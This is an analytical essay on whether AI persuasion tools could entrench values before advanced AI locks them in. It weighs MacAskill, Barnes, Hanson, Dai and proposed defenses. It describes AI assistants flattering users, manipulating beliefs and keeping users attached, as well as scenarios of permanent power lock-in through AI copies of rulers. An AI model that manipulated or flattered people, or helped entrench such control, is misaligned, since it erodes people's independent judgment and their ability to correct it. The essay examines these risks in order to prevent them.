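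Rulers might also stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If people could design their successors, whether AI systems or children, a dictator could make sure that future citizens would never rebel, and wouldn't need to watch them. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones have better views. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's morals might end it unintentionally, even in a society without a dictator.

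People may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs directly. A believer might choose to be certain regardless of any evidence, and an activist might do so to prove her loyalty. MacAskill expects social pressure to push ordinary people in the same direction. Such editing would go further than Barnes's virtual preacher by preventing the doubts that the preacher has to answer one by one.

Not all of this technology has to exist when someone first takes control. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty more. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, its chance of surviving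 ten periods would be 35 percent, and its chance of surviving longer would keep falling towards zero. So the government has to keep reducing its risk, quickly enough that the risks from all future periods add up to a small total.

### From persuaded people to permanent values

None of these mechanisms requires persuasion tools. Forethought's essay lists rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs long before computers, including Pope Innocent III, whose crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France. A ruler like that would probably try to lock in his values even without persuasion tools. Anyone who blames these tools for lock-in therefore has to show that they make it more likely or change which values get locked in. They might do so in four ways.

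The people who direct advanced AI might already have entrenched values. Whoever writes the constitution for an AI-run state will put in what they believe at the time. This could involve very few people, perhaps a cabinet and the heads of a few companies, so an assistant could have more effect by hardening the views of fifty of them than those of fifty million voters. We can learn little about such people from the experiments on flattery and persuasion, because they have staff to contradict them but may also have more reason than most to distrust critics. Their values may also have been rigid before they used an assistant, in which case it made no difference.

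Persuasion could also give leaders a motive for lock-in. MacAskill mentions highly persuasive new ideologies among the upheavals that might accompany very fast AI progress, and as one reason those in power would want to secure their position. A government that feared a rival's AI would win over its citizens could decide to entrench its own values first, even if the fear was exaggerated.

The commenter on Kokotajlo's post who wrote about "attractive" values pointed out that people who have been persuaded also see nothing to reverse. Their new values could therefore be locked in without being entrenched. Suppose a campaign convinces most of a country that foreigners' interests count for nothing, but a good counter-argument would still win many people back. If the government asks the public that month which values its AI should enforce, people will answer sincerely and see no reason to wait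 for a counter-argument.

The same reader considered the usual reply that values will drift anyway, so that people in the distant future will hold whatever values suit their technology and it hardly matters what anyone believes now. The reader found this fairly unpersuasive, because many people may eventually try deliberately to make the future good, and their efforts could stop the drift. But the reader conceded that this might take so long that the effects of today's changes would disappear first. If so, persuasion in 2026 would matter little, even though some later persuasion would matter enormously.

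How much to worry about drift also depends on what a drifted future would be worth. Suppose the ideal future is worth 1 and the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, is worth 0. Someone who cares as much about preventing drift as about preventing extinction in a world that has already drifted must value the drifted future at 1/2, and someone who cares ten times as much about preventing drift must value it at 1/11. The reader thought a ratio of ten was very hard to justify, given how unsure people should be about morality.

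The reader had assumed that the values best suited to a new situation would usually resemble the ones people already held. Kokotajlo replied that he doubted ideas adapt so quickly, and that technology might come to change faster than ideas can. He also imagined people who, as a joke, program a persuasion tool to make them want as many paperclips as possible. It works, and because they now want paperclips, they keep improving the tool and using it on themselves so that they never stop wanting them. He called this example extremely unrealistic, but expected people to do something similar with the ideologies they already have, and so prevent their own values from drifting.

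Finally, divided societies may fail to agree to keep their options open. Suppose two blocs could each hand their laws to an AI now or wait a century and think. If both wait, each gets 10. If both act now, each gets 4. If only one acts, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. A bloc that thinks the other will wait with probability p expects 10p from waiting and 7p + 4(1 − p) from acting, so it should wait only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Both would prefer that both wait, but if each bloc hears from its AI assistants that the other's promises are lies, p may drop below the threshold even when both are sincere.

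The payoffs are invented, and an easy way to check what the other side is doing would help a lot. Still, this bridge seems the strongest of the four, because it requires only a loss of shared sources, without anyone being a fanatic or the tools changing anyone's values.

### Would anything really last that long?

The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of *What We Owe the Future* but rejected much of what it says about lock-in. His review on Overcoming Bias, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots" and people keep rewriting it to do new things.

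An AI system could consult a stored, exact copy of its first version, which a city can't do with its founders. This would help detect later copies whose goals had changed, as long as people knew how to give an AI stable goals in the first place, which is an unsolved part of AI alignment. Interpreting the original rules would be harder. The founding AI might have a rule that protects "persons" and then have to decide, 5,000 years later, whether it covers minds of a kind nobody had imagined. A perfect copy of the rule wouldn't settle that, and each ruling could move the system further from what its makers wanted.

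Hanson also doubts that one power will take over. He thinks the only scenario in the book that comes close to explaining such a takeover is a sudden leap in which a single AI surpasses everyone else, and he considers such leaps unlikely. MacAskill's later essay depends less on a single power taking over, since Forethought's scenarios include countries that lock in their own values separately and blocs that hold defended territory. Hanson adds that even a world ruler's lock-in would not last forever, because aliens would compete with it in roughly a billion years. This objection matters little in practice, since a billion years of lock-in would still be bad enough.

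Hanson's most troubling objection is to MacAskill's proposal for a long period of reflection before anyone takes irreversible steps, with limits on how far one country or value system can outcompete the others. Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to enforce this could lock in values itself, and would probably do so much sooner than open competition would. MacAskill recognized part of this problem, which he called the "lock-in paradox": people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. If Hanson is right, a world government set up to protect two fragmented blocs from each other might be more dangerous than the fragmentation.

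The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *The Scope of Longtermism* that people rarely have options whose expected effects on the distant future outweigh their nearer effects. In his view, the chance of a lasting effect falls quickly as the effect gets bigger, and people often have about as much reason to expect a distant harm as a distant benefit. He allows exceptions, such as tracking asteroids, but restricting persuasive AI looks less like one. An asteroid strike is plainly bad, whereas restricting a persuasive AI in 2026 might protect either open debate or the prejudices of the day.

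MacAskill replies to such doubts that past change is weak evidence that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that an unsettled process can come to rest, so his case depends on whether the technologies he describes would remove the causes of change. Although he is a leading defender of the lock-in argument, he doesn't claim to be sure. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. That would leave about two-thirds of the variance in 2100.

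### Barnes's timetable

Persuasion tools can shape the values that advanced AI inherits only if they have time to work before it arrives. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) therefore counts only scenarios in which the tools arrive at least a year before AI that can plan far ahead, and it gives a 15 percent probability for the highly competent persuader and 30 percent each for the companion and the assistant. Barnes expected persuasion tools to come first because persuasion needs less foresight. A developer can train a persuader on conversations that last minutes or hours and check people's opinions a few days later. The system can start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and the attitudes listeners express provide early feedback. An AI that had to act in the world for years would get much slower and vaguer feedback.

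She also described pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for society five and ten years later. The five-year scenarios are for the end of 2026.

| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions | Nearly all teenagers have tried one, and 30% of young single people use one regularly | No figure | Perhaps 5% of people use one, with embarrassment |
| Assistants | Much less good than a human assistant | Useful but limited, and hard to leave | Useful, and obviously not very trustworthy |
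| Flattering answers | Companies try to keep users attached to companions | Assistants learn to argue for what the user already thinks | Researchers work more on good answers than on persuasion |
| Limits on romantic chatbots | Some moral panic, but no ban | China bans them | A ban for under-18s |
| Truthfulness | Companies tune automatic corrections until people believe them | People try to rate assistants but disagree about what truthfulness means | Researchers choose sensible, cautious targets |

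Teenagers' use of AI companions is close to the pessimistic version. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. But only a third used them for social interaction or relationships, so the survey doesn't show the emotional bond that is part of Barnes's test. She also expected people to meet their companions in virtual reality, which is still unusual.

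Assistants have spread as widely as she expected, and in some ways they have become more capable than she expected, since none of her five-year scenarios included a system that could out-argue champion debaters. It is less clear whether users are stuck with one product. ChatGPT's large market share could reflect habit, quality or the difficulty of moving years of stored conversations elsewhere.

Barnes correctly predicted that assistants would tend to side with their users. She also expected them to give weak versions of the other side's arguments, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment a sycophantic AI still brought people's decisions closer together, apparently because it raised points they had overlooked.

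Governments have chosen to regulate companion chatbots without banning them. A California law signed in October 2025 requires the chatbots to tell users they are machines when a person might be misled, and to remind children to take breaks. The governor vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed this one. Character.AI, a large companion chatbot company, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November, though no general ban required it. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that addressed emotional dependence but did not forbid romantic chatbots outright.

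The central version looks accurate on truthfulness. The US government and xAI both say they want truth-seeking AI, but people who distrust either are unlikely to accept its definition of truth. In Barnes's best ten-year outcome, independent groups certify truthful assistants and most people prefer to use them. That outcome isn't due until 2031, and progress towards it has hardly begun.

### How much time is left

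Barnes's threshold for the end of the interval has two parts. AI must be able to make general plans across domains over months, well enough to do 90 percent of a chief executive's job. It must also be either widely used or superhuman in a strategically important field, such as hacking or persuasion. Wide use would probably follow quickly, since hundreds of millions of people already have assistants that developers can upgrade, so most of the uncertainty is about planning.

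AI agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, which is well beyond what they could do when Barnes wrote. This progress suggests that the interval could close within a few years. But software tasks usually have a clear goal and a quick way to test the result, whereas a chief executive may not learn for months that hiring someone was a mistake. Nobody has publicly shown an AI that can do most of a chief executive's job for months, so the interval still appears to be open.

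The length of the period before AGI is very uncertain. Forethought's 2025 essay cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. That left almost a one in four chance of waiting twenty years or more, long enough for an AI tutor to take a child through school. Such a long wait now looks less likely because agents have improved so fast since then.

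Nobody has run Barnes's assistant test on ChatGPT or its rivals. If one of them already passes, then the assistant she gave a 30 percent chance has arrived, probably at least a year before planning AI, as her forecast required. But a year is too short for much of her argument. Fear of a rival's AI might take a decade to produce separate schools and news sources, and selection among ideologies takes generations. If planning AI arrives in three years, neither process will have got far, and premise 3 will be true only of fast changes, such as an assistant's effect on the views of people who use it every day.

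However, a short interval makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, because the resulting state doesn't have to last long. It also makes it less important whether Barnes's three systems ever appear. A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* thought Barnes had concentrated on exotic possibilities and suggested a more ordinary one for 2026, in which one censor with AI would do the work of hundreds or thousands, and propaganda would be twice as effective as in 2020, without any charming avatars. Nobody has good figures for either effect, and Kokotajlo's failed forecast about propaganda is a reason for doubt, but a change like this could arrive in a few years.

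Some of the risk would remain even if persuasion tools had almost no effect before advanced AI arrived. Where lock-in depends on a few decision-makers, the temporary state needs to last only months. Companies could also keep selling persuasive assistants after advanced AI arrived, perhaps while governments were still arguing over what it should enforce. Suppose those arguments take eighteen months and end in a vote. If a government wanted to win, regular conversations with a popular assistant might keep opinion shifted by a few points until the vote, even if the effect of each conversation soon faded. That could be enough to decide a close vote, and the AI would go on enforcing the result after the voters had changed their minds.

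## Moral reflection: what would be lost, and whether defenses preserve it

Locking in one set of values would be a loss only if people would otherwise have found better ones (premise 6). This requires that today's values contain serious mistakes and that moral reflection corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

### Why today's values might be mistaken

Respectable people accepted slavery for most of recorded history. Aristotle defended it, and in the eighteenth century a Church of England missionary society ran a slave plantation in Barbados. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that almost every past society did something terrible that most of its members thought acceptable, so ours probably does too. He also argued that a society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as misjudging who matters morally or what harms them. If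 a society faces fifteen independent questions of this kind and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it has a 46 percent chance of getting them all right (0.95¹⁵).

This argument works without assuming that today's values are correct. Eighteenth-century planters and modern Europeans can't both be right about slavery, so at least one confident society was badly wrong. The argument therefore avoids the objection that it uses today's values to condemn the past and then concludes that nobody should trust them.

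The objection that things have improved is harder to answer. A society that has abolished slavery and given women the vote may have fewer mistakes left to find. Enslaved people also never needed an argument to see what was wrong. They ran away, rebelled and, when they could, published their own accounts. This suggests the main fault was that nobody in power had to listen to them. Democracies have partly repaired that fault, but only for those who can speak and vote, which leaves out animals, people not yet born and most foreigners.

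Even if a society's values contain a serious mistake, that isn't enough to establish premise 6, because careful thought can make values worse. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers reasoned their way to supporting eugenics, and more than thirty American states passed laws to sterilize people they considered unfit. Let p be the chance that a society's values now contain a serious mistake, q the chance that reflection would correct it, and r the chance that reflection would introduce one if there were none. Reflection lowers the chance of a serious mistake if pq is greater than (1 − p)r. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.2, reflection lowers an 80 percent chance to 60 percent but raises a 30 percent chance to 35 percent. People who are fairly sure that their society has the right values therefore have less reason to want more reflection, so the case for premise 6 depends heavily on Williams's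 argument.

### What reflection needs

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth. He thought even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. An AI assistant can list the arguments for pacifism, but a pacifist who went to prison for refusing to fight also shows what a person may have to endure for that belief.

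Mill also wanted people to carry out "experiments of living" so that others could see how different ways of life turn out. Homogenization would leave fewer experiments. Fragmentation would keep the results from reaching outsiders, and entrenchment would stop the results from changing anyone's mind.

Reflection also takes time, and it is unclear how much of that time AI could save. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, distinguishes learning, or forming more accurate beliefs, from changing what one values. AI could greatly speed up learning by producing arguments and evidence in parallel, but he thinks people's values change at a human pace. A man might learn in an afternoon what researchers know about raising a disabled child, but he might need years of raising one to find out how it changes what he wants from life.

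In practice the two are hard to separate. British campaigners formed their committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. They spent part of those twenty years collecting evidence about the ships, which AI could have made much quicker. The rest may have been the time voters and politicians needed to see the trade as something they could do without. If Torges is right, advanced AI could cut reflection short just by arriving soon, even if nobody used a persuasion tool.

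### The long reflection

MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a pause before anyone takes irreversible steps, which would begin once humanity had made itself safe from catastrophe. Ord has suggested something similar. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) quotes a description by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In it, civilization might spend tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before deciding, for example, whether to spread to the stars. In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. According to Torges, people in the field now take seriously the idea that a few weeks or months might be enough, because AI would do much of the thinking.

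Stocker doubts that humanity could remove the main risks without first making very consequential decisions. He also questions whether people could keep up the reflection for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment, and whether moral philosophy works in isolation from practical life. If people learn what matters partly by living with the consequences of their choices, a civilization that postpones its biggest choices may have less to learn from.

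*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* also quotes Hanson's objection that many small, connected choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, nobody voted to build cities around cars, but undoing that now would be very expensive. Hanson thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war.

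These are good reasons to doubt that a planned pause of thousands of years would work, but premise 6 doesn't depend on such a pause. It requires only that the ordinary, untidy reflection that ended the slave trade would have continued. Someone who considers the long reflection impossible or oppressive can still object to moral change stopping in 2035.

### When agreement comes too early

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman showed how a community of sensible people can agree too soon. In his model, scientists choose between two methods. Each uses the one they currently think is better, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If bad luck convinces everyone that the better method is worse, nobody tries it again, so no new result can correct the mistake. Communities in which everyone hears from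 everyone else agree faster but settle on the worse method more often.

Suppose an old drug cures half of patients, and a new one cures either 60 percent or 40 percent. Ten doctors each think there is a 60 percent chance that the new drug is better, and in fact it is. If one of them tries it on ten patients, there is about a 17 percent chance that four or fewer recover. If that happens and she tells the others, all ten should now be at most 40 percent sure that the new drug is better, so they all use the old one and never find out that the new one is better. If instead each doctor treats ten patients with the new drug before hearing from the others, the chance that their 100 combined results mislead them is only about 2 percent.

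Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. A bacterium causes most ulcers, but after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, most researchers blamed acid for about thirty years.

The result has limits even in science. Zollman found that disagreement helps only if it eventually ends. Scientists who are both stubborn and cut off from one another may never agree on the better method, so his model counts against lasting fragmentation as well as hasty agreement. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that communicating less helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the two methods are almost equally good or there is little evidence.

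Some moral questions resemble the choice between drugs in Zollman's model. For centuries, many European parents believed that a child who was never beaten would turn out badly, and because most parents beat their children, there were few unbeaten children to test this on. Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, and other countries could then see what happened. But the scientists in Zollman's model agree about what counts as success. A father who thinks the purpose of upbringing is obedience could look at the same Swedish teenagers and conclude that the ban had failed. The model therefore supports premise 6 where moral disagreements depend on how things turn out, but has little bearing on disagreements over what to aim for.

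### If there are no moral truths

Much of premise 6 holds even if there are no moral truths, because many values depend on factual beliefs. A cook might boil lobsters alive because he thinks they feel nothing. A review for the British government in 2021 found strong evidence that lobsters are sentient, and a law passed the next year recognized them as sentient. If the cook's belief were entrenched, he would keep boiling them for a reason he would reject if he looked at the evidence.

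Two people who start with the same values and know all the facts might still end up disagreeing because they heard the arguments in a different order. In that case, moral reflection would not lead to a single set of values. Premise 6 would then need a weaker form, in which the locked-in values fall outside the whole range that people could reach by methods of reflection they accept. Nobody knows how wide that range is. If it is very wide, it might include most of the values that anyone is likely to lock in.

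Someone who thinks no standard outside herself could make her values wrong might welcome lock-in of those values, since she would have no obvious reason to want different values to replace them. But most people want to remain open to correction, often because they now reject some of what they believed when they were younger. That preference gives them a reason to oppose lock-in, though some people lack it. If there are no moral truths, a fanatic who knows the facts and wants his values fixed forever isn't making a mistake, but everyone else still has reason to stop him.

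### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

Values can keep changing without any reflection, because someone may be steering them. At least three tests might separate legitimate change from manipulation.

The first is whether people would endorse the change if they learned how it came about. This would expose much trickery, but skilful manipulation might also produce the endorsement. Asking people's earlier selves as well would help, but the philosopher L. A. Paul, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess in advance. A woman who doesn't want children might love being a mother, so her earlier self shouldn't have a veto. The paper also cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. This is fairer, but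 it doesn't settle how much weight each self should get, or whether a self produced by manipulation should get any.

The second test is whether the method works better for true claims than for false ones. A method that doesn't is no better than Dai's imagined argument machine. One response, described in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, is to refuse to change one's mind about ancient history however good an amateur's argument seems. Accuracy seemed to make little difference to persuasion in the debater study, which is a bad sign for conversations with a single AI. People who doubt that moral truths exist could instead ask whether the method works better for views that survive good objections.

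The third test is whether people can still stop using the system, hear other views and return to their old ones without losing their job or family.

The three cases below give different results.

| | Would they endorse it on learning how it came about? | Does the method favour true claims? | Can they still leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abolitionist campaign uses AI | Probably | Only if people can check the claims and hear replies | Yes |
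| A believer asks an AI to keep her faith strong | Yes, she asked for it | No, it would work for any faith | Yes, but she may stop wanting to |
| A population becomes tolerant because its assistants favour tolerance | Perhaps, but they are judging by their new values | No, if other training would have worked as well | Only if other assistants differ |

If the British abolitionists of 1788 had had an AI that wrote to every buyer of sugar, it might have told a devout grocer how many people died on the ships and quoted the passages of scripture most likely to move her. Everything in the letter could have been true, and she would probably have been grateful for it later. But the sugar merchants could have used the same AI to send her true facts about jobs in Bristol. Even though its cause was just, the abolitionists' campaign would pass the second test only if she heard both sides and could check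 what they told her. Those conditions also helped people in the debate experiments.

The believer's case is hard because she is an adult making a choice about her own life. Religious orders have long experience with such choices. A Catholic novice waits at least a year before taking vows, and her first vows are temporary, so she has to consider leaving at set times. An AI that answers each doubt as it arises gives the believer no such occasion. She could ask for one, perhaps a month each year without the AI, and a tool that offered this would be much easier to defend.

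Most readers of this report will like the outcome of the third case, so they can easily overlook how it came about. If people become tolerant because their assistants give them reasons they can examine, this is ordinary moral learning. But if the assistants merely describe tolerant people a little more warmly, different choices by the developers might have moved the population towards contempt just as easily. People who became tolerant this way might also struggle to defend their tolerance against a persuasive opponent, as Mill warned.

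The second test is the most relevant to premise 6, because if a method works equally well for any conclusion, the outcome depends on who chooses the conclusion. It is also the hardest to apply to values. Outsiders can much more easily check whether people can leave, so a regulator would probably have to start with that.

### Convincing and correct

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai explains why the second test is so hard to apply to moral arguments. A mathematical proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and repairing flaws, but a philosophical argument may never reach a point where everyone can be sure it is over.

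He compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier answers. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. If philosophers agreed tomorrow that eating meat was wrong, they might have reached the final answer, or somebody might find a decisive objection in 300 years.

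This makes it risky to train AI to be good at moral philosophy. As a commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* pointed out, asking people whether an argument persuaded them is as easy in philosophy as in any other subject, but nobody has much idea what would make a philosophical argument correct. A developer who rewards arguments that impress professional philosophers will get an AI that is good at impressing them. In notes for one of its podcasts, Forethought raises the opposite danger, that people who reject every moral conclusion that looks weird to them could lock in something mediocre. In 1700, such people would have rejected the equality of men and women.

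Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to earlier arguments. An AI might learn to imitate people's evaluations, but he expects it to have much more trouble learning the other two parts, because there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas and the gradual change in how people think isn't visible. An AI that had learned only to evaluate could still search for the argument it rated highest, but people might not accept that argument after another century of thought.

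One commenter on Dai's post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they agree with one another and with people who reason under good conditions. Dai thought this could work but was riskier than understanding philosophy properly, because all the models might fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Another commenter objected that philosophy has never been good at answering questions and is useful mainly for dividing big questions into pieces that other fields can answer. If so, philosophers may never settle the big moral questions, however long people wait.

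More recently, Dai wrote that a good future seems to need a breakthrough that identifies the right way to reflect on values and is so convincing that everyone eventually agrees. An excellent persuader could also appear to meet this demanding standard. Dai also regards morality as partly a contest for status, which people rarely admit because admitting it lowers their status. If he is right, people may adopt whichever position makes them look good, even when the arguments are perfect.

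### Truthful-AI standards

In the best outcome Barnes describes, independent groups certify some AI systems as truthful. On disputed questions, these systems tend to report what different people think instead of giving their own answer, so most users are fairly happy with them. She suggests that developers start with guarantees on narrow subjects and widen them gradually. She also wants someone to write a good guide for the people who rate AI answers. Other companies would probably use it to save themselves the work, just as the AI company AI21 copied OpenAI's terms of use.

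Researchers can already measure truthfulness on settled questions, but moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers to score against. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked language models 817 questions, many of them based on popular misconceptions, such as whether a broken mirror brings bad luck. The best model they tested answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people.

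A standard can also stop people from discussing something that turns out to be an open question. Barnes gives the example of Facebook, whose fact-checking led it to remove posts suggesting that Covid came from a laboratory. This is one way even careful work on truthfulness could lock in existing assumptions, as she warned. Reporting every group's view doesn't remove this problem, because someone has to decide which groups count. In 1750, a certified AI would have reported what planters, merchants, clergymen and perhaps a few Quakers thought of slavery, but probably not what enslaved people thought of it.

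The best reply is that every AI system has built-in assumptions, and a published standard at least lets outsiders find them and argue about them. Rather than list approved truths, the standard could require an AI to give its sources, say how sure it is and correct its errors. It could also require the body in charge to review the rules every few years. This reply is persuasive as long as some of the reviewers form their views without relying on the certified systems. If they all ask certified assistants whether the standard is sound, the review will probably miss any assumption the assistants share with the standard.

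### Personal filters

A filter protects the person who uses it instead of setting a rule for everyone. Barnes imagined a browser extension that removes anything that doesn't come from a certified human or a certified truthful AI. She also suggested a tool that would edit text and video to convey the same ideas with less charisma, for example by using less attractive actors.

There is little direct evidence about how well such tools would work, but they could block more honest messages than manipulative ones. Suppose 1 in 100 messages is manipulative, and a filter catches 90 percent of those while wrongly blocking 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it would block 9 manipulative ones and about 50 honest ones. The blocked honest messages would probably include many unfamiliar arguments, because few of the examples used to train the filter would resemble them.

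Removing charisma could also remove evidence. In 1789, Olaudah Equiano published an account of his enslavement that helped turn British readers against the slave trade. Readers of a version without the emotion would still have learned the dates and prices, but much less about what slavery was like.

A user could reduce both problems by having the filter label suspicious messages instead of hiding them, and by occasionally checking a sample of any it blocks. But people who fear manipulation are the least likely to do this, and a parent or a church might choose the settings for someone else.

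### Political neutrality

AI companies can also try to stop their assistants from taking sides. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The test checks, among other things, whether a model states political opinions of its own or covers one side more fully than the other. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier ones. Anthropic published a similar test the same year, which gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as for essays supporting and opposing a policy, and compares the quality of the answers.

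These tests could catch a crude slant that would push a whole population one way. They are weaker evidence about subtle influence, because the companies test their own products, use AI to grade the answers, and look at single answers instead of effects on users over years.

A neutral assistant also has to be neutral between particular positions, usually those of current politics. In Britain in 1750, both main parties accepted the slave trade, so an assistant that was fair to both would have had no reason to mention it. An assistant that is neutral between today's parties could likewise leave out whatever both are wrong about. Companies may also find it safest to have assistants avoid controversial subjects, as they do in Barnes's optimistic scenario. That would reduce the risk of manipulation, but people who get most of their information from an assistant would hear fewer arguments about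 the questions where they need them most. A company could reduce the first problem by also testing whether its assistant gives a fair account of views that neither party holds, such as pacifism or abolishing animal farming.

### AI mediation

AI can also help people who disagree find a position they can share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the state should provide free childcare. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings as an election would. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises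 it.

The research involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements also took account of minority criticisms. This is encouraging evidence against fragmentation, because people with opposing views read and answered one another's criticisms.

However, the system looks for statements that people will endorse, which may have little to do with whether they are right, and it doesn't check facts. Suppose four members of a group think hens should have larger cages, and the fifth thinks nobody should keep hens. A statement in favour of larger cages and "further discussion of animal welfare" might satisfy all five. If thousands of groups adopted statements like it, the fifth person's view could disappear from public debate before anyone had tested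 it, much as Zollman's scientists can abandon the better method.

Publishing the objections beside the agreed statement would help. American courts do this with dissenting opinions. In 1896, John Marshall Harlan was the only Supreme Court justice to vote against racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and lawyers were still using his dissent when the Court rejected segregated schools in 1954.

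### Training AI on moral change

Developers usually train AI on the preferences people have now, which may include today's moral mistakes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, proposed training it on how values change. They trained 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, two for each century, as stand-ins for the people of the time. An AI system then learns from one century's stand-in after another. In one task it has to keep up with changing values, and in another to anticipate them. In a third, its answers are also used to retrain the stand-ins, so it can hold their values back or push them forward.

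The researchers compared systems that simply followed each century's values with systems that extended past trends. If approval of a practice fell from 80 percent to 60 and then 40 over three centuries, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 20 percent. Straight-line forecasts never produced the best score. The best score came sometimes from simply following current values and sometimes from a forecast that allowed the speed of change to vary. On the third task, the best scores of these two approaches were almost the same (38.6 and 39.0).

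Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. Nearly all the texts were in English, and the stand-ins had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends. They were also versions of Llama 3, which was trained on modern text before any medieval text, so the thirteenth-century model did not closely resemble a thirteenth-century person.

The scoring is a bigger problem. The researchers say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but in the second and third tasks, a system scores higher the closer it gets to the values of later centuries, which in effect treats whatever came later as progress. A system that extended the trends of 1880 to 1925 might well have recommended more eugenics. If people had adopted its forecast because morality seemed to be heading that way, they would have made the forecast come true. The researchers also acknowledge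 that extending trends can't easily explain how new moral ideas arise. They suggest having AI reason about moral philosophy instead, but that requires a way to tell correct arguments from convincing ones, which is the problem Dai raised.

Tomašev and colleagues have a more modest aim, which is to stop assistants from holding people to their old values. In their model, circumstances slowly change, and people's values follow. Each person also has an assistant with a picture of that person's values, which lags behind because it comes partly from the past. The assistant pulls its user towards that picture. Let v be how far the best-adapted values move each year, w how quickly people learn from their circumstances, α how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ how quickly it updates its picture. If everyone's circumstances change at the same steady rate, the model's equations imply that people's values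 eventually trail behind by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Suppose that, as a population ages, the best-adapted view of how much people should do for elderly relatives moves by 1 point a year on a 100-point scale, and that w is 0.1. Without assistants, people trail that view by 10 points. With an assistant that pulls with a strength of 0.2, they trail by 30 points if it updates at a rate of 0.1, but by only 14 if it updates at a rate of 0.5. An assistant that updates quickly as its user's views change therefore adds much less to the lag.

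Faster updating doesn't solve everything. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their own values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap", in which a user and an assistant that are both out of date keep agreeing. The model also measures success by how well people's values fit the society around them, so an abolitionist in a slave-owning economy could score as badly adapted. The researchers say they make no ethical claims and that resisting social processes may sometimes be morally necessary.
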